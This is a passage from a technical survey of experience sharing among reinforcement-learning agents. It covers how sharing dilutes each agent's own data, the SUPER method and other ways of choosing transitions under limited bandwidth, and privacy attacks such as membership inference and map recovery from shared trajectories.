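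Guaranteeing each agent a minimum share of its own data seems the simplest remedy, but the evidence on whether it works appears contradictory. Ostrovski and colleagues closed the gap when half of the training data was the agent's own, but Lin and colleagues saw no improvement when they ensured that, on average, at least half of each agent's training data was its own.

The amount of fresh data probably explains the difference. In the tandem experiment, the second agent acted throughout and filled a whole buffer of its own. In the group of ten, an agent's own data made up only a tenth of the buffer. Lin and colleagues drew half the batches from that tenth and the other half from the whole buffer, so the agent's own data made up 55% of its training samples. Each of its own transitions was sampled 11 times as often as a borrowed one, but this gave the agent no new evidence about its mistakes.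 Builders should therefore keep each agent acting rather than only replay the same few records.

With N robots that each send a fraction β of their transitions to all the others, a receiver's own share of the incoming data is:

own share = 1 / (1 + β(N − 1))

For each agent in a fleet of forty to keep 20% of its own data in its training mix, β can be at most about 0.10. The tandem experiment's range of 10% to 20% own data is only a starting point, since it comes from one pair of agents on four games.

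In their world-model experiments, Chen and colleagues let a passive agent collect its own data only when needed. Every 5,000 steps, they ran four test episodes and divided the model's prediction error on those episodes by its error on stored data. If the ratio exceeded 1.35, the agent collected 2,000 transitions with its own policy. The agent performed roughly as well as one with a fixed 10% share of self-collected data, but its own share averaged only 5.67%. That figure excludes the test episodes. In the warehouse, four test episodes of 500 steps would take 2,000 steps, as many as one round of collection. Robots that already act during training can compute the ratio from their normal episodes instead.

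When collecting more real experience is impractical, a learned model can supply simulated experience instead. *MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) replaced 5% of each training batch with a model's predictions of what would follow the actions the agent would currently choose. This kept learning stable at eight updates per environment step, a rate at which Q-learning often becomes unstable. However, the agent has to train the model, and in a shared warehouse the model would also have to predict the other robots' behaviour.

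### Pooled data or pooled parameters?

Agents that pool their data often share a network too, which makes it hard to tell whether the data or the network is causing a problem. Lin and colleagues gave each agent its own network, so a shared network cannot explain the curse of diversity.

Pooled parameters can also do harm without any off-policy data. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, compared separate and shared networks in two simple games, using an on-policy method. One game rewards agents for choosing different actions and the other for choosing the same one. With 16 agents, the average rewards were:

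| Game | Separate networks | One network | One network that receives the agent's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different actions | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Same action | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

In the first game, the agents' gradients (the changes each agent's data would make to the network) partly opposed one another, even when the network was given each agent's number. But a shared network works very well when all agents must act alike. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar reversal when one policy handles several phases of a task. A single policy did best while the phases required similar behaviour but lost its lead as they diverged, and adding parameters did not help.

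In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) had 900 agents share one Q-network and one replay buffer. The agents were placed on a grid, where each repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours and saw only its own last action and theirs. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who defect earn nothing. If only one defects, it earns 1 + D and the other loses D, so a larger D makes the game harsher.

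Cooperation declined steadily as the agents explored more during training, and it declined faster in harsher games. This held across 30 random seeds and various network sizes, buffer sizes and optimisers. Weng and Lee attribute the decline mainly to the shared network, which has to represent conflicting experience from agents in different situations. To support this, they divided the agents at random into ten groups with one network each. Heavy exploration then no longer lowered the level of D at which cooperation broke down, and that level recovered somewhat.

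This comparison is weak support for their explanation. The groups cooperated much less from the outset, so Weng and Lee had to define breakdown as cooperation below 15%, compared with 55% for the single network. The groups' cooperation was less sensitive to exploration, but it also had less room to fall. Weng and Lee also do not specify whether each group had its own buffer. If it did, the experiment changed both the data and the parameters at once.

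In a more informative experiment, they added the current exploration level and the stage of training to each observation, much like the fingerprint of Foerster and colleagues. With both signals, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased, although the agents still shared one network and one buffer. Pooling alone therefore does not make the breakdown inevitable. Outdated records are also an unlikely cause, because 900 agents fill a buffer of 90,000 transitions in 100 steps, and training lasts 95,000 steps.

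Together, these studies show that sharing a network and sharing a replay buffer can each harm learning, but Weng and Lee's experiments cannot show which one did so in their game. Testing all four combinations of one or several networks with one or several buffers could separate the two effects. Only the runs with separate networks and a shared buffer would show what to expect from sharing trajectories alone.

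### What to log

Training loss is a poor guide, since the forked agents reduced their error on the data while their performance collapsed. Several other measurements are more useful:

| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Receiver's own share of its training data | Falls below 10% to 20% |
| Effective sample size of the weighted data | A small fraction of the actual size |
| Predicted value minus the return obtained, in the receiver's own episodes | Positive and growing |
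| Error on new own transitions divided by error on stored ones | Stays well above 1 |
| Difference in value between the best action and the next | Shrinks towards zero |
| Similarity of the gradients from own and borrowed batches | Stays negative |

The effective sample size can drop very low without ruining the result. In Shitanda and colleagues' experiments with a simulated robot hand, it fell to 2.2% of the actual size under SAPG but stayed between 76% and 94% with their penalty on divergence. Yet SAPG's final return was only 6% below that of their full method. A low value is therefore a reason to check the other measurements, but it doesn't prove harm by itself.

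Comparing predicted values with actual returns catches only some failures. Ostrovski and colleagues found strong and growing overestimation in about 12 of the 57 games, but the passive agent also did badly in many of the other games.

The error ratio in the fourth row must be computed on transitions that the receiver produced itself. Voelcker and colleagues tested a value network for a simulated walking dog on a held-back 5% of the recorded transitions, and on new transitions made by resetting the simulator to the held-back states and letting the current policy choose the action. The error was higher on the held-back transitions than on the training data, and higher still on the policy's own actions. An ordinary validation set would therefore have understated the problem. Real robots can't be reset to a stored state, but they can measure the error on each new transition before training on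 it. The threshold of 1.35 applies to a world model's prediction error, so a value network would need its own threshold.

The fifth measurement, from Weng and Lee, is the difference in value between cooperating and defecting. It shrank towards zero as exploration increased, even though the values themselves stayed stable and training appeared to converge. How much a given difference matters depends on how the agent chooses its actions. Under the rule and settings Weng and Lee used in tests, the agent chooses the better action 99% of the time when the difference is 0.5, but only 73% of the time when it is 0.1.

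The last measurement is a test for shared networks, adapted to shared data. The receiving agent computes one gradient from its own batch and another from a borrowed batch, then compares their directions. A negative similarity means the borrowed data is undoing some of what the agent learns from its own data. This can happen by chance in a single small batch, so only a lasting pattern is a concern.

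These signs are all indirect. The direct test is to compare the sharing robots with robots that learn independently for the same number of steps. The independent robots need a separate run, because a robot learning alone in a warehouse full of sharing robots also has to compete with them for deliveries. If the sharing robots do worse, the builder can lower β or accept data from fewer senders.

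## Choosing which experience to send when bandwidth is limited

Lowering the sharing fraction β raises the receiver's own share of its training data, and it also reduces traffic. For each step that all the agents take together, the traffic in bytes is:

traffic = N × R × β × b

Here N is the number of agents, R is the number of receivers to which an agent sends each transition separately, and b is the size of a transition in bytes.

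### What a transition costs to send

In Pursuit, a game from the PettingZoo library of multi-agent environments, eight agents chase thirty randomly moving evaders on a grid. According to the library's *Pursuit* documentation page, each pursuer observes the 7-by-7 area around it in three layers, which show walls, allies and opponents. An observation therefore has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 values. A transition contains two observations, an action and a reward, so it has 296 values and takes up 1,184 bytes at four bytes per value.

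If each of eight agents sends every transition to the other seven, they transmit 8 × 7 × 1,184 bytes, or about 66 kB, per joint step. With β = 0.1, they transmit 6.6 kB. Over 800,000 steps, the totals are 53 GB and 5.3 GB.

This comparison overstates the reduction in traffic. An agent that shares everything can send each observation only once, which halves the traffic for full sharing to about 33 kB. Selected transitions seldom follow one another, so the agent must send both observations for each. Sending a tenth of the transitions therefore reduces traffic by about 80%, not 90%.

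Two other changes save bandwidth without affecting what the agents learn. The values in a Pursuit observation are whole numbers from 0 to 30, so each fits in one byte, and a transition shrinks to 299 bytes. If all the agents are within radio range, one broadcast reaches every receiver, so R is 1 instead of 7.

| Traffic per joint step in Pursuit | Point to point | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, as separate transitions | 66 kB | 9.5 kB |
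| Everything, each observation once | 33 kB | 4.8 kB |
| β = 0.1 | 6.6 kB | 0.95 kB |
| β = 0.1, one byte per observation value | 1.7 kB | 0.24 kB |

Broadcasting matters even more in a large fleet. For forty warehouse robots with 100-kilobyte camera images, setting β = 0.1 reduces point-to-point traffic from 78 GB per episode to 15.6 GB. Broadcasting everything takes only 2 GB, and broadcasting a tenth takes 0.4 GB. A builder who can broadcast should do that before working on selection, although broadcasting doesn't reduce how much each robot has to receive and store.

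Distance can cancel part of this gain. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) compares how much communication is needed to send all agents' data to a central learner in two kinds of network. The amount grows in proportion to the number of agents, N, when every agent can reach the learner directly. If the agents form a line and relay one another's messages, it grows with N², because the farthest agent's data has to make N hops.

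### How SUPER selects transitions

Gerstgrasser and colleagues designed a method for sending only a few transitions, called SUPER (Selective Multi-Agent Prioritized Experience Relay). Each agent learns independently with DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer. SUPER adds one step to each round of training:

1. Every agent acts for a few steps and puts its new transitions in its own buffer.
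2. Every agent computes the absolute TD error of each new transition with its own network, and sends the transitions with high errors to all the others, which put them straight into their buffers.
3. Every agent draws a batch from its own buffer and trains on it as usual.

The idea comes from prioritised experience replay, in which a single agent replays transitions with large TD errors more often, because large errors suggest it still has something to learn. SUPER agents use the same measure to choose which transitions to send. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested three rules for this choice, each based on the TD errors of the agent's last k transitions, with k = 1,500 by default.

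The quantile rule sends a transition if its error is among the largest βk in the window. With β = 0.1 and k = 1,500, the error must be among the 150 largest.

The Gaussian rule approximates this without storing or sorting the errors. It sends a transition if its error exceeds μ + cσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of recent errors and c is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability β.

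The stochastic rule sends each transition with a probability proportional to |δ|ᵅ, where δ is the transition's error. To send a fraction β of a window of k transitions on average, it sets each probability to βk × |δ|ᵅ / Σ|δ|ᵅ, capped at 1, with the sum taken over the window.

Suppose robot A's window contains ten transitions with absolute errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.0, and β is 0.2. The transition with the largest error is a delivery.

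- Under the quantile rule, A sends the two transitions with the largest errors, 0.9 and 2.0.
- For the Gaussian rule, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.55 and c is 0.84, so the threshold is 0.96. A sends only the delivery.
- Under the stochastic rule with α = 1, the errors add up to 5, so the probability is 2 × |δ| / 5. A sends the delivery with probability 0.8, the transition with error 0.9 with probability 0.36, and those with error 0.1 with probability 0.04 each.

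Two of the paper's formulas contain errors that an implementer would need to correct. The printed Gaussian rule multiplies c by the variance σ² instead of the standard deviation σ, so the selection depends on the scale of the rewards. In the example, the printed threshold is 0.75, so A sends two transitions. If all errors were ten times as large, the threshold would be 30, above the largest error of 20, and A would send nothing. The printed stochastic rule omits the factor k, so an agent following it would send about β transitions per window instead of βk. The traffic measured in the paper under that rule matched the target, so the code presumably includes the factor.

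The Gaussian rule also sends too much when the target is low. In the tests, agents using it never sent much less than 1% of their transitions, even with a target of 0.01%. A long tail of large errors could cause this by itself. If absolute errors followed an exponential distribution, the rule would send 10% at a target of 10%, but 0.9% at a target of 0.01%. The quantile rule has a lower limit too, since one transition is the smallest possible share of a 1,500-transition window. At a target of 0.01%, agents using the quantile rule sent about 0.1%.

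### What SUPER gained

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested SUPER with β = 0.1 on Pursuit, where at least two pursuers must surround an evader to earn the main reward, and on two games between teams. In Battle, two teams of six fight each other. In Adversarial Pursuit, the game of predators and prey, only the prey share. The opposing teams in these two games followed fixed policies trained beforehand. The average returns were:

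| Method | Pursuit | Battle | Adversarial Pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 181 | 9.5 | −720 |
| SUPER, quantile rule | 455 | 17.1 | −506 |
| SUPER, Gaussian rule | 374 | 16.3 | −480 |
| SUPER, stochastic rule | 266 | 7.4 | −583 |
| Sharing everything | 148 | 9.3 | −569 |
| One shared network | −139 | 15.2 | −269 |
| Shared Experience Actor-Critic | 33 | −2.7 | −993 |

In Pursuit, the quantile rule raised the return from 181.4 to about 454.5 after 800,000 steps. The standard deviations were 4 and 6, so chance can't explain the difference, even with so few runs (the paper reports three seeds in one sentence and five in another). The quantile and Gaussian rules also beat independent learning in three other multi-agent games and in two-player Space Invaders.

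A shared network was by far the best method in Adversarial Pursuit and about as good as SUPER in Battle, but it failed in Pursuit, where agents have to approach an evader from different sides.

The poor scores of Shared Experience Actor-Critic (SEAC) are weak evidence about the effect of selecting which experience to share. SEAC trains on each batch once and then discards it, while SUPER's agents replay their experience, and even DQN without sharing beat SEAC on all three tasks. In a longer run of Pursuit, SEAC caught up after about eight million steps.

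A better test of selection keeps the learning algorithm the same and changes only what the agents send. In Pursuit and Battle, neither sharing everything nor sharing a random subset significantly improved on independent DQN. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues varied β, the target fraction of experiences shared, from 0.0001 to 1 in Pursuit, the return peaked between 0.01 and 0.1. Sharing everything ended with a slightly lower return than sharing nothing.

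The random subset is the more informative of these controls. With eight agents and β = 0.1, a receiver's own data makes up 59% of what enters its buffer, whether the senders choose by TD error or at random. The gain over random selection must therefore come from which transitions the agents send.

It is harder to tell why sharing everything failed, because the receivers also get all the useful transitions and use prioritised replay to find them. But each agent's own transitions then make up only one eighth of its buffer. The buffer's 120,000 transitions also cover fewer steps as sharing increases, from 120,000 without sharing to about 70,000 with β = 0.1 and 15,000 with full sharing. A run with a buffer eight times as large would show how much of the failure comes from this shorter memory.

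Full sharing can also help. In Adversarial Pursuit, it achieved about 70% of the quantile rule's improvement. It also improved Q-learning in the foraging tasks tested by Christianos and colleagues, although Gerstgrasser and colleagues summarise that test in a footnote as showing no improvement. Those tasks had at most four agents, compared with eight in Pursuit, so sharing diluted each agent's own data less.

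### When the sender's TD error misleads

SUPER uses the sender's TD error to estimate how much the receiver could learn. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call this a heuristic and don't expect it to work when the agents' situations are entirely different. It can also fail between identical robots if one has learned more than the other. For example, after fifty deliveries, robot A predicts the reward almost perfectly, so its TD errors are small and it stops sending transitions from its deliveries. Robot B, which has never made a delivery, would have a TD error of about 1 on the same transitions.

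B may not get the whole route even if B was there from the start. On A's first delivery, only the last transition has a large error. A then learns the value of the earlier steps by replaying its own buffer, so their errors may be small by the time it takes the route again. SUPER considers each transition only once, just after the agent records it, so it may never send the middle of the route. Tan's hunters avoided this by sending the complete episode after a capture. SUPER's test games have more frequent rewards than the warehouse does. In Pursuit, for example, an agent earns a small reward just for touching an evader.

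Random rewards can also make A keep sending transitions that neither robot can learn to predict any better. Suppose a door opens on 10% of attempts and going through it is worth 1. A has correctly learned to value an attempt at 0.1, but its TD error is still 0.9 whenever the door opens, so it keeps sending these transitions.

The transitions A sends also bias B's value estimates. In 100 attempts, A records ten openings with an error of 0.9 and ninety refusals with an error of 0.1. If the threshold is between these values, A sends only the ten openings. B has made ten attempts of its own, one of which produced an opening. Its buffer now contains eleven openings in twenty attempts, so B values an attempt at 0.55 instead of 0.1.

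An importance weight for the sender's policy can't correct this, because A selected transitions by outcome, not by action. With the stochastic rule, A can attach the probability with which it sent each transition, and B can divide the transition's weight by that probability, which restores the right proportions on average. This is impossible with the quantile and Gaussian rules, because they never send the refusals. The stochastic rule may therefore be the safest where outcomes are random, although it did worst in SUPER's tests and would make training noisier.

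Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest two explanations for the poor results of random sharing. An agent may, by chance, never send an important transition, and one that it does send must still be sampled from the receiver's buffer before the receiver can learn from it.

Another proposal is to use the receiver's TD error instead of the sender's. The receiving robot, B, can compute this easily once a transition has arrived, but by then the robots have already used the bandwidth. To compute it before sending, the sending robot, A, would need B's current network, or a model that predicts B's errors and is updated as B learns.

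### Letting the receiver ask

A receiver can also describe the experience it lacks. In the pole-balancing experiments of Souza and colleagues, each agent divided every observation variable into intervals and counted its transitions for each combination of intervals and action. It marked combinations with ten transitions or fewer as unexplored and posted this map as its request. The other agent then replied with transitions chosen at random from the marked combinations.

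Souza and colleagues measured how many episodes an agent needed to complete the task:

| Selection | Average episodes | Failed runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 318 | 0 |
| Two agents, random transitions | 318 | 0 |
| Two agents, unexplored regions | 154 | 0 |
| Single agent, prioritised replay | 300 | 0 |
| Two agents, prioritised replay, sender's TD error | 460 | 26 |
| Two agents, prioritised replay, unexplored regions and TD error | 207 | 5 |

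When agents requested experience from regions they had not explored, each needed half as many episodes. The two agents together needed 309 episodes, nearly the same as one agent alone, so a well-chosen borrowed episode was about as useful as one the agent collected itself.

Selecting by the sender's TD error made learning 53% slower, which seems to contradict SUPER. Souza and colleagues suspect that the receiver's buffer was the cause. It gave every new arrival the highest priority, so a steady stream of borrowed transitions may have kept the agent from replaying its older ones. The volume of borrowed transitions was also much higher than SUPER's best range. A pole-balancing episode lasts at most 200 steps, and an agent that drops the pole after 20 adds 20 transitions of its own and up to 128 borrowed ones. The slowdown may therefore be due to the large batches and the priority given to new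 arrivals as much as to selection by TD error.

Adding agents beyond the second helped only a little. The median fell from 254 episodes with one agent to 111 with two and 99 with four, then rose to 123 with ten. Souza and colleagues limited the size of each reply but not the total an agent received.

The map works well for the four variables of pole balancing, but a Pursuit observation has 147 values, and dividing the range of each into even two intervals would give 2¹⁴⁷ combinations. A warehouse robot could count visits by its position, direction and load instead of using the whole observation.

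Castagna replaces counting with an estimate of uncertainty that also works for large observations. It builds on random network distillation, in which an agent trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The trained network imitates poorly on inputs unlike those it was trained on, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an input is. Castagna's version takes the whole transition as input, including the action and reward. One of the selection criteria favours transitions about which the receiver is much less certain than the source, within a fixed transfer budget.

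This should cope better with the random door. Once an agent has seen enough openings and refusals, its uncertainty estimates for both outcomes fall, whereas the TD error stays high. But to compare the two agents' uncertainty, one must send the other its estimates or its estimator network, which also uses bandwidth.

### Sending when something happens

Under SUPER's quantile rule, an agent sends about the same number of transitions whether or not it has useful data. Before the first delivery in the warehouse, all TD errors come from the network's random starting values, yet with β = 0.1 each robot still sends about 50 transitions per episode. An event trigger instead sends data only when some quantity crosses a fixed threshold.

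Dahal and Vaezi (2025), in *Selective Experience Sharing in Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management*, used a trigger to decide when mobile phone base stations share experience. Each station has an agent that adjusts the transmission power for each of its users and the direction of the beam. A signal meant for one cell can disturb users in the next. A station shares a transition only if the interference its users receive from the other cell exceeds −110 dBm, roughly the level of background noise. Below that level, the stations hardly affect each other.

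In simulation, the stations shared about a quarter of their transitions and achieved 98% of the throughput per unit of spectrum that full sharing did. Performance was clearly worse without sharing. Unlike a TD error, the trigger for sharing has a physical meaning and doesn't depend on a half-trained network.

The reward function may explain why so few transitions were enough. Dahal and Vaezi penalize an agent by 100 whenever interference reaches the same threshold that triggers sharing. By their formulas, every shared transition is therefore an example of what to avoid, and each station learns what works from its own data.

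The evidence for the trigger itself is limited. Dahal and Vaezi simulated only two cells with three users each, so each station had only one other station to send to. They also didn't compare their trigger with sending a random quarter of the transitions, the control that made SUPER's results convincing. The records contain users' coordinates, so sharing them still carries a privacy risk even when it uses less bandwidth.

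Other triggers respond to a change in the agent's beliefs. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents searching an area together send a message only if the entropy of their beliefs (a measure of uncertainty) has changed by more than a threshold since the last message. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) instead transfers one correct answer from another model when all the receiver's own attempts at a question have failed.

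With a trigger, unlike a quota, the builder doesn't know in advance how much traffic to expect. Early in training, almost every transition may exceed the threshold. Robots could combine the two methods by sending only transitions above a minimum error, starting with the largest errors and stopping at the quota.

### World models with limited bandwidth

*Efficient Information Sharing for Training Decentralized Multi-Agent World Models* (Zeng and Zhang, 2025) applies SUPER's Gaussian rule to agents that learn a model of their environment. Each agent has its own copy of DreamerV2, which compresses observations into an internal state, predicts how that state will change, and trains the policy on imagined trajectories. The agents can therefore share two kinds of data.

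In the first method, the agents share real transitions. Each agent uses all agents' data to learn how the state changes and to predict rewards, the end of the episode and the available actions. It trains the parts that reconstruct observations and actions only on its own data. In the second method, each agent learns its model from its own data but trains its policy and critic on all agents' imagined trajectories.

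Selecting transitions for a world model requires a combined measure, because the model has several losses on different scales. Zeng and Zhang proceed as follows:

1. They compute four losses for each new transition: three for the predictions of reward, episode end and available actions, and one for the gap between the predicted and the inferred internal state.
2. From each loss they subtract its recent mean, and then divide by its recent standard deviation.
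3. They take the largest of the four results, so that one very bad prediction is enough to select the transition.
4. They apply the Gaussian rule to this number, with a window of 1,500 transitions and the standard deviation in the formula.

For imagined trajectories, they use only the critic's loss.

Zeng and Zhang tested both methods on small StarCraft battles, with ten runs each. Without a bandwidth limit, both methods won more often than independent learning in all four battles. They also beat a central model with shared parameters in two of the battles, where the teams were evenly matched. Zeng and Zhang suspect that agents with shared parameters all attack or retreat at the same time.

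They then varied β between 0.01 and 1 in two of the battles. In a battle of two agents against one enemy, the best fraction was about 0.01 for real transitions and 0.05 for imagined trajectories. Sharing everything was not reliably better than sharing a small fraction. With two agents, half of the receiver's data is still its own under full sharing, so dilution is a less likely explanation here than in Pursuit. The additional transitions may have contained little new information.

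In a battle between two teams of three marines, imagined trajectories at β = 0.01 gave the highest win rate. Combining both kinds of sharing did not help much more than either one alone in that battle.

At the same β, the two methods send different amounts of data. An imagined trajectory has 15 steps and includes the internal states. If the recurrent part of the state has 256 values, the size of the paper's hidden layers, one trajectory takes at least 15 kB, about as much as 13 Pursuit transitions. The internal states must also mean the same thing in the receiver's model as in the sender's. Giving all agents the same starting parameters helps, but their models can diverge as they learn from different data. B would then train its policy on states that its own model would never produce.

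### Compression and lost messages

After selecting the transitions, agents can compress them. Most recent work on compression concerns messages other than transitions. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) compresses learned messages between agents to between 20% and 80% of their original size with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses for images. In at least one task, agents with compressed messages still did much better than agents without communication. Compressing a camera image in a replay buffer could remove a detail the receiver needs, such as the number on a shelf.

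The saving can be larger when the receiver can already predict most of a message. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (2026) describes a controller that guides a remote agent using messages that get shorter as the agent's policy approaches the controller's. This method used 12 times less traffic than sending the actions and 41 times less than sending the rewards. Warehouse robots could apply the same principle by sending only the parts of an image that differ from a stored map, but none of these studies tested it on shared transitions.

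Compression makes each message smaller but not less frequent. *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication Constraints* (2026) points out that most such methods still communicate at every iteration. Off-policy agents don't need to, because a transition remains usable in a replay buffer for a while. In *MAGIC-MASK* (2025), agents broadcast summaries every 50 steps of the observations that matter most to their decisions, although the tests used at most four agents and a perfect channel.

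Real channels lose messages. *Hybrid Belief Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Coordinated Spatial Exploration* (2026) gave each transition a fixed chance of being lost before it reached the replay buffer. Learning remained stable when up to 40% of transitions were lost, and performance declined gradually even at 80%. Robots that share everything can therefore skip retransmission. With selective sharing, however, each lost transition is one the sender considered important, and SUPER never resends it, so confirming receipt makes sense.

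### Setting the fraction

The formula for traffic also gives the largest β that a channel allows. Suppose forty robots with cameras take one step per second and share a radio channel that carries 250 kB per second. Each selected transition contains two images totaling 200 kB. If the robots broadcast, they produce 40 × β × 200 kB per second, so β can be at most 0.031. If each robot sends its transitions separately to the other 39, the limit is 0.0008, which is less than one transition per episode.

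Requiring at least 20% of a receiver's data to be its own also limits β, to about 0.10 for forty robots. The channel's limit of 0.03 is tighter, and it lies within the range that worked best in Pursuit, a game with eight agents. But thirty-nine senders at β = 0.03 deliver more borrowed data than seven senders at β = 0.1, so a large fleet should also try lower values.

Before buying radios, the builder can check the selection rule in a simulator by computing both the sender's and the receiver's TD error for a sample of transitions and measuring how much their top fractions β overlap. If the overlap is hardly greater than chance, the robots need requests or a physical trigger instead. The training runs should also test sending a random subset of the same size, since a rule that can't beat random selection doesn't justify its extra settings.

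## Protecting private information in shared trajectories

Robot A may reveal its owner's secrets even if it sends only a tenth of its transitions, because a single camera image can be enough. If A and B work for rival firms, a builder has to consider what B could learn from A's record besides how to make deliveries, and who else could learn it.

### What each field reveals

Observations show the places where an agent works and the people in them. A warehouse image may contain a rival's stock, a customer's address or a worker's face. In a medical system, an observation may be a patient's history and test results. Sharing trajectories is a particular problem for bystanders, who gain nothing from it and usually don't know about it.

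Rewards show what the owner wants. A reward for delivering a shelf reveals a customer's order, and a larger reward for another shelf probably means its order is more urgent.

The actions in agent A's shared trajectories reveal its policy, which may be its owner's most valuable asset. Agent B can copy the policy by training a network to predict A's actions from A's observations. Copying is faster if A also shares its action probabilities. If A turns left at a junction with probability 0.7, B needs about 100 recorded visits to estimate this to within 0.05, but a single shared probability gives the exact value. Shared Experience Actor-Critic and LASER both require senders to attach these probabilities.

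Researchers differ on which fields of a trajectory to protect. *Local Differential Privacy for Regret Minimization in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Pike-Burke and colleagues, 2020) treats the states and rewards as sensitive. *Preserving Expert-Level Privacy in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Vinod and colleagues, 2024) instead protects the choices of the experts who produced the data, such as doctors, but not the rewards or the way the environment responds. A hospital that used only this second method would leave its patients' information unprotected.

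The risk also depends on who is looking:

- A peer receives the trajectories and can simply read them.
- A central server collects everyone's trajectories, and its operator could later use them for another purpose.
- An outsider sees only the final policy, for example by buying a trained robot and watching it work.

Only the outsider needs an attack to get at the data. (Agents that send gradients instead of records are still exposed, since *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reconstructs trajectories from them.)

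### Recovering a floor plan from a policy

In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) recovered maps from the policies of navigation agents. They had noticed that an agent trained on one map kept following its old route after they removed all the obstacles. The agent had memorised the map, so its actions contained information about where the obstacles had been.

They generated 20 floor plans of 7 by 7 cells and trained agents to reach a fixed goal on each. An agent sensed only its distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions. The attacker could query the policy but not see its parameters, and knew the reward function and some rules of construction, such as that walls are one cell thick. The attack went as follows:

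1. Generate random maps that obey the rules.
2. Work out the best policy for each map and score how closely it matches the policy under attack.
3. Keep the best maps, combine pairs of them, make small random changes and score the results.
4. Repeat this, run the whole search from eight random starts and choose the map with the highest score.

With agents trained by policy gradient, which output action probabilities, the attack correctly identified 95.83% of cells as free or blocked, making about two errors per map. With Q-learning agents, which reveal only their chosen action, it identified 89.55%, making about five errors. Random search reached 69% and 61% respectively, so much of each score requires no skill. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the extra information in the probabilities, though the training algorithms also differed.

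In a second attack, they identified which of several known environments a policy was trained in. They trained "shadow" policies in every candidate environment, recorded how well each policy did in all of them, and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier picked the right one of six body configurations for a simulated hopping robot 81% of the time, and the right one of five road surfaces for a simulated car 94% of the time.

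Pan and colleagues suggest that policies which generalise to new environments would be harder to attack, because they don't need to memorise one map. Pooling trajectories from many warehouses might therefore make the final policy leak less about each warehouse, even though it gives more people access to the raw records. No experiment described here has tested this.

### Detecting whether a trajectory was in the training data

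A membership inference attack determines whether a particular record was part of a model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if the record comes from a patient at a clinic that treats only one disease.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues attacked off-policy agents that had learned three simulated movement tasks from stored trajectories. They paired each candidate trajectory with one produced by the trained policy from the same starting state, kept only the actions, and used a classifier to predict whether the policy had been trained on the candidate. To train the classifier, they built shadow models whose training data they knew.

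The classifier's accuracy exceeded 84% for single trajectories and 97% for batches of trajectories, and it rose with trajectory length. It fell considerably when the classifier was trained on actions sampled at random from the whole batch. The policy therefore retains information about the order of the actions, even though a replay buffer shuffles the transitions before training. The classifier may partly recognise the behaviour policy that produced the data rather than the individual trajectory, which would be just as bad for a firm that wants to conceal its participation.

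More recent attacks are stronger. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. These models learn by imitating demonstrations instead of from rewards, but their training data also consists of trajectories. The researchers fine-tuned each model on half of a dataset, then tried to identify which records came from that half. They report the AUC, the probability that the attack scores a training record higher than a record from the other half, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

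The simplest attack by Peng and colleagues compares the model's action with the recorded one, since a model reproduces its training data more closely. For OpenVLA, an open-source model, the AUC was 0.92 for single transitions and 1.00 for whole trajectories. Another attack, which used only the smoothness of the model's actions along a trajectory, reached an AUC of 0.999 for OpenVLA but only about 0.61 for another model. Peng and colleagues also report that several attacks on OpenVLA found all the training trajectories at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. However, they tested only 100 trajectories that were not used for training, so this result means there were no false alarms in 100, and the true rate could be higher.

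The defences that reduced leakage also reduced task success. Adding noise to the actions or rounding them lowered success sharply, because precise control depends on the same fine detail that the attack exploits. Randomly switching off parts of the network lowered the attack's AUC on single transitions to 0.72, with a task success rate of 67%. Stopping training early didn't help much, because leakage and skill rose together.

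*Leaky Students* (2026) uses membership inference to test whether a record was used to train a language model by on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's evaluation of the student's own answers. The attack samples answers from the student and checks whether they are more probable under the student than under reference models that were not trained on the record.

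Peng and colleagues point out that data owners can also use membership inference attacks to find out whether someone has trained on their data without permission.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Deleting the rewards from a trajectory doesn't fully hide the owner's aims. Inverse reinforcement learning uses observed behaviour to estimate a reward function that would make that behaviour sensible. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be heading for shelf 12 or shelf 40. At each of three junctions, a robot going to shelf 12 would turn left with probability 0.9, and one going to shelf 40 would do so with probability 0.2. If A turns left all three times, the odds in favour of shelf 12 are (0.9/0.2)³, or about 91 to 1.

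Pan and colleagues note that more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour, so the method can't always identify the exact rewards. But a rival may not need them, because knowing which shelves A visits most often could be enough to estimate its owner's sales.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Removing names or blurring faces stops only the attacks that the builder has thought of. Differential privacy instead limits what anyone can infer about a protected record, whatever else they know. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as a training algorithm with added noise, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one protected record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outputs O:

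Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

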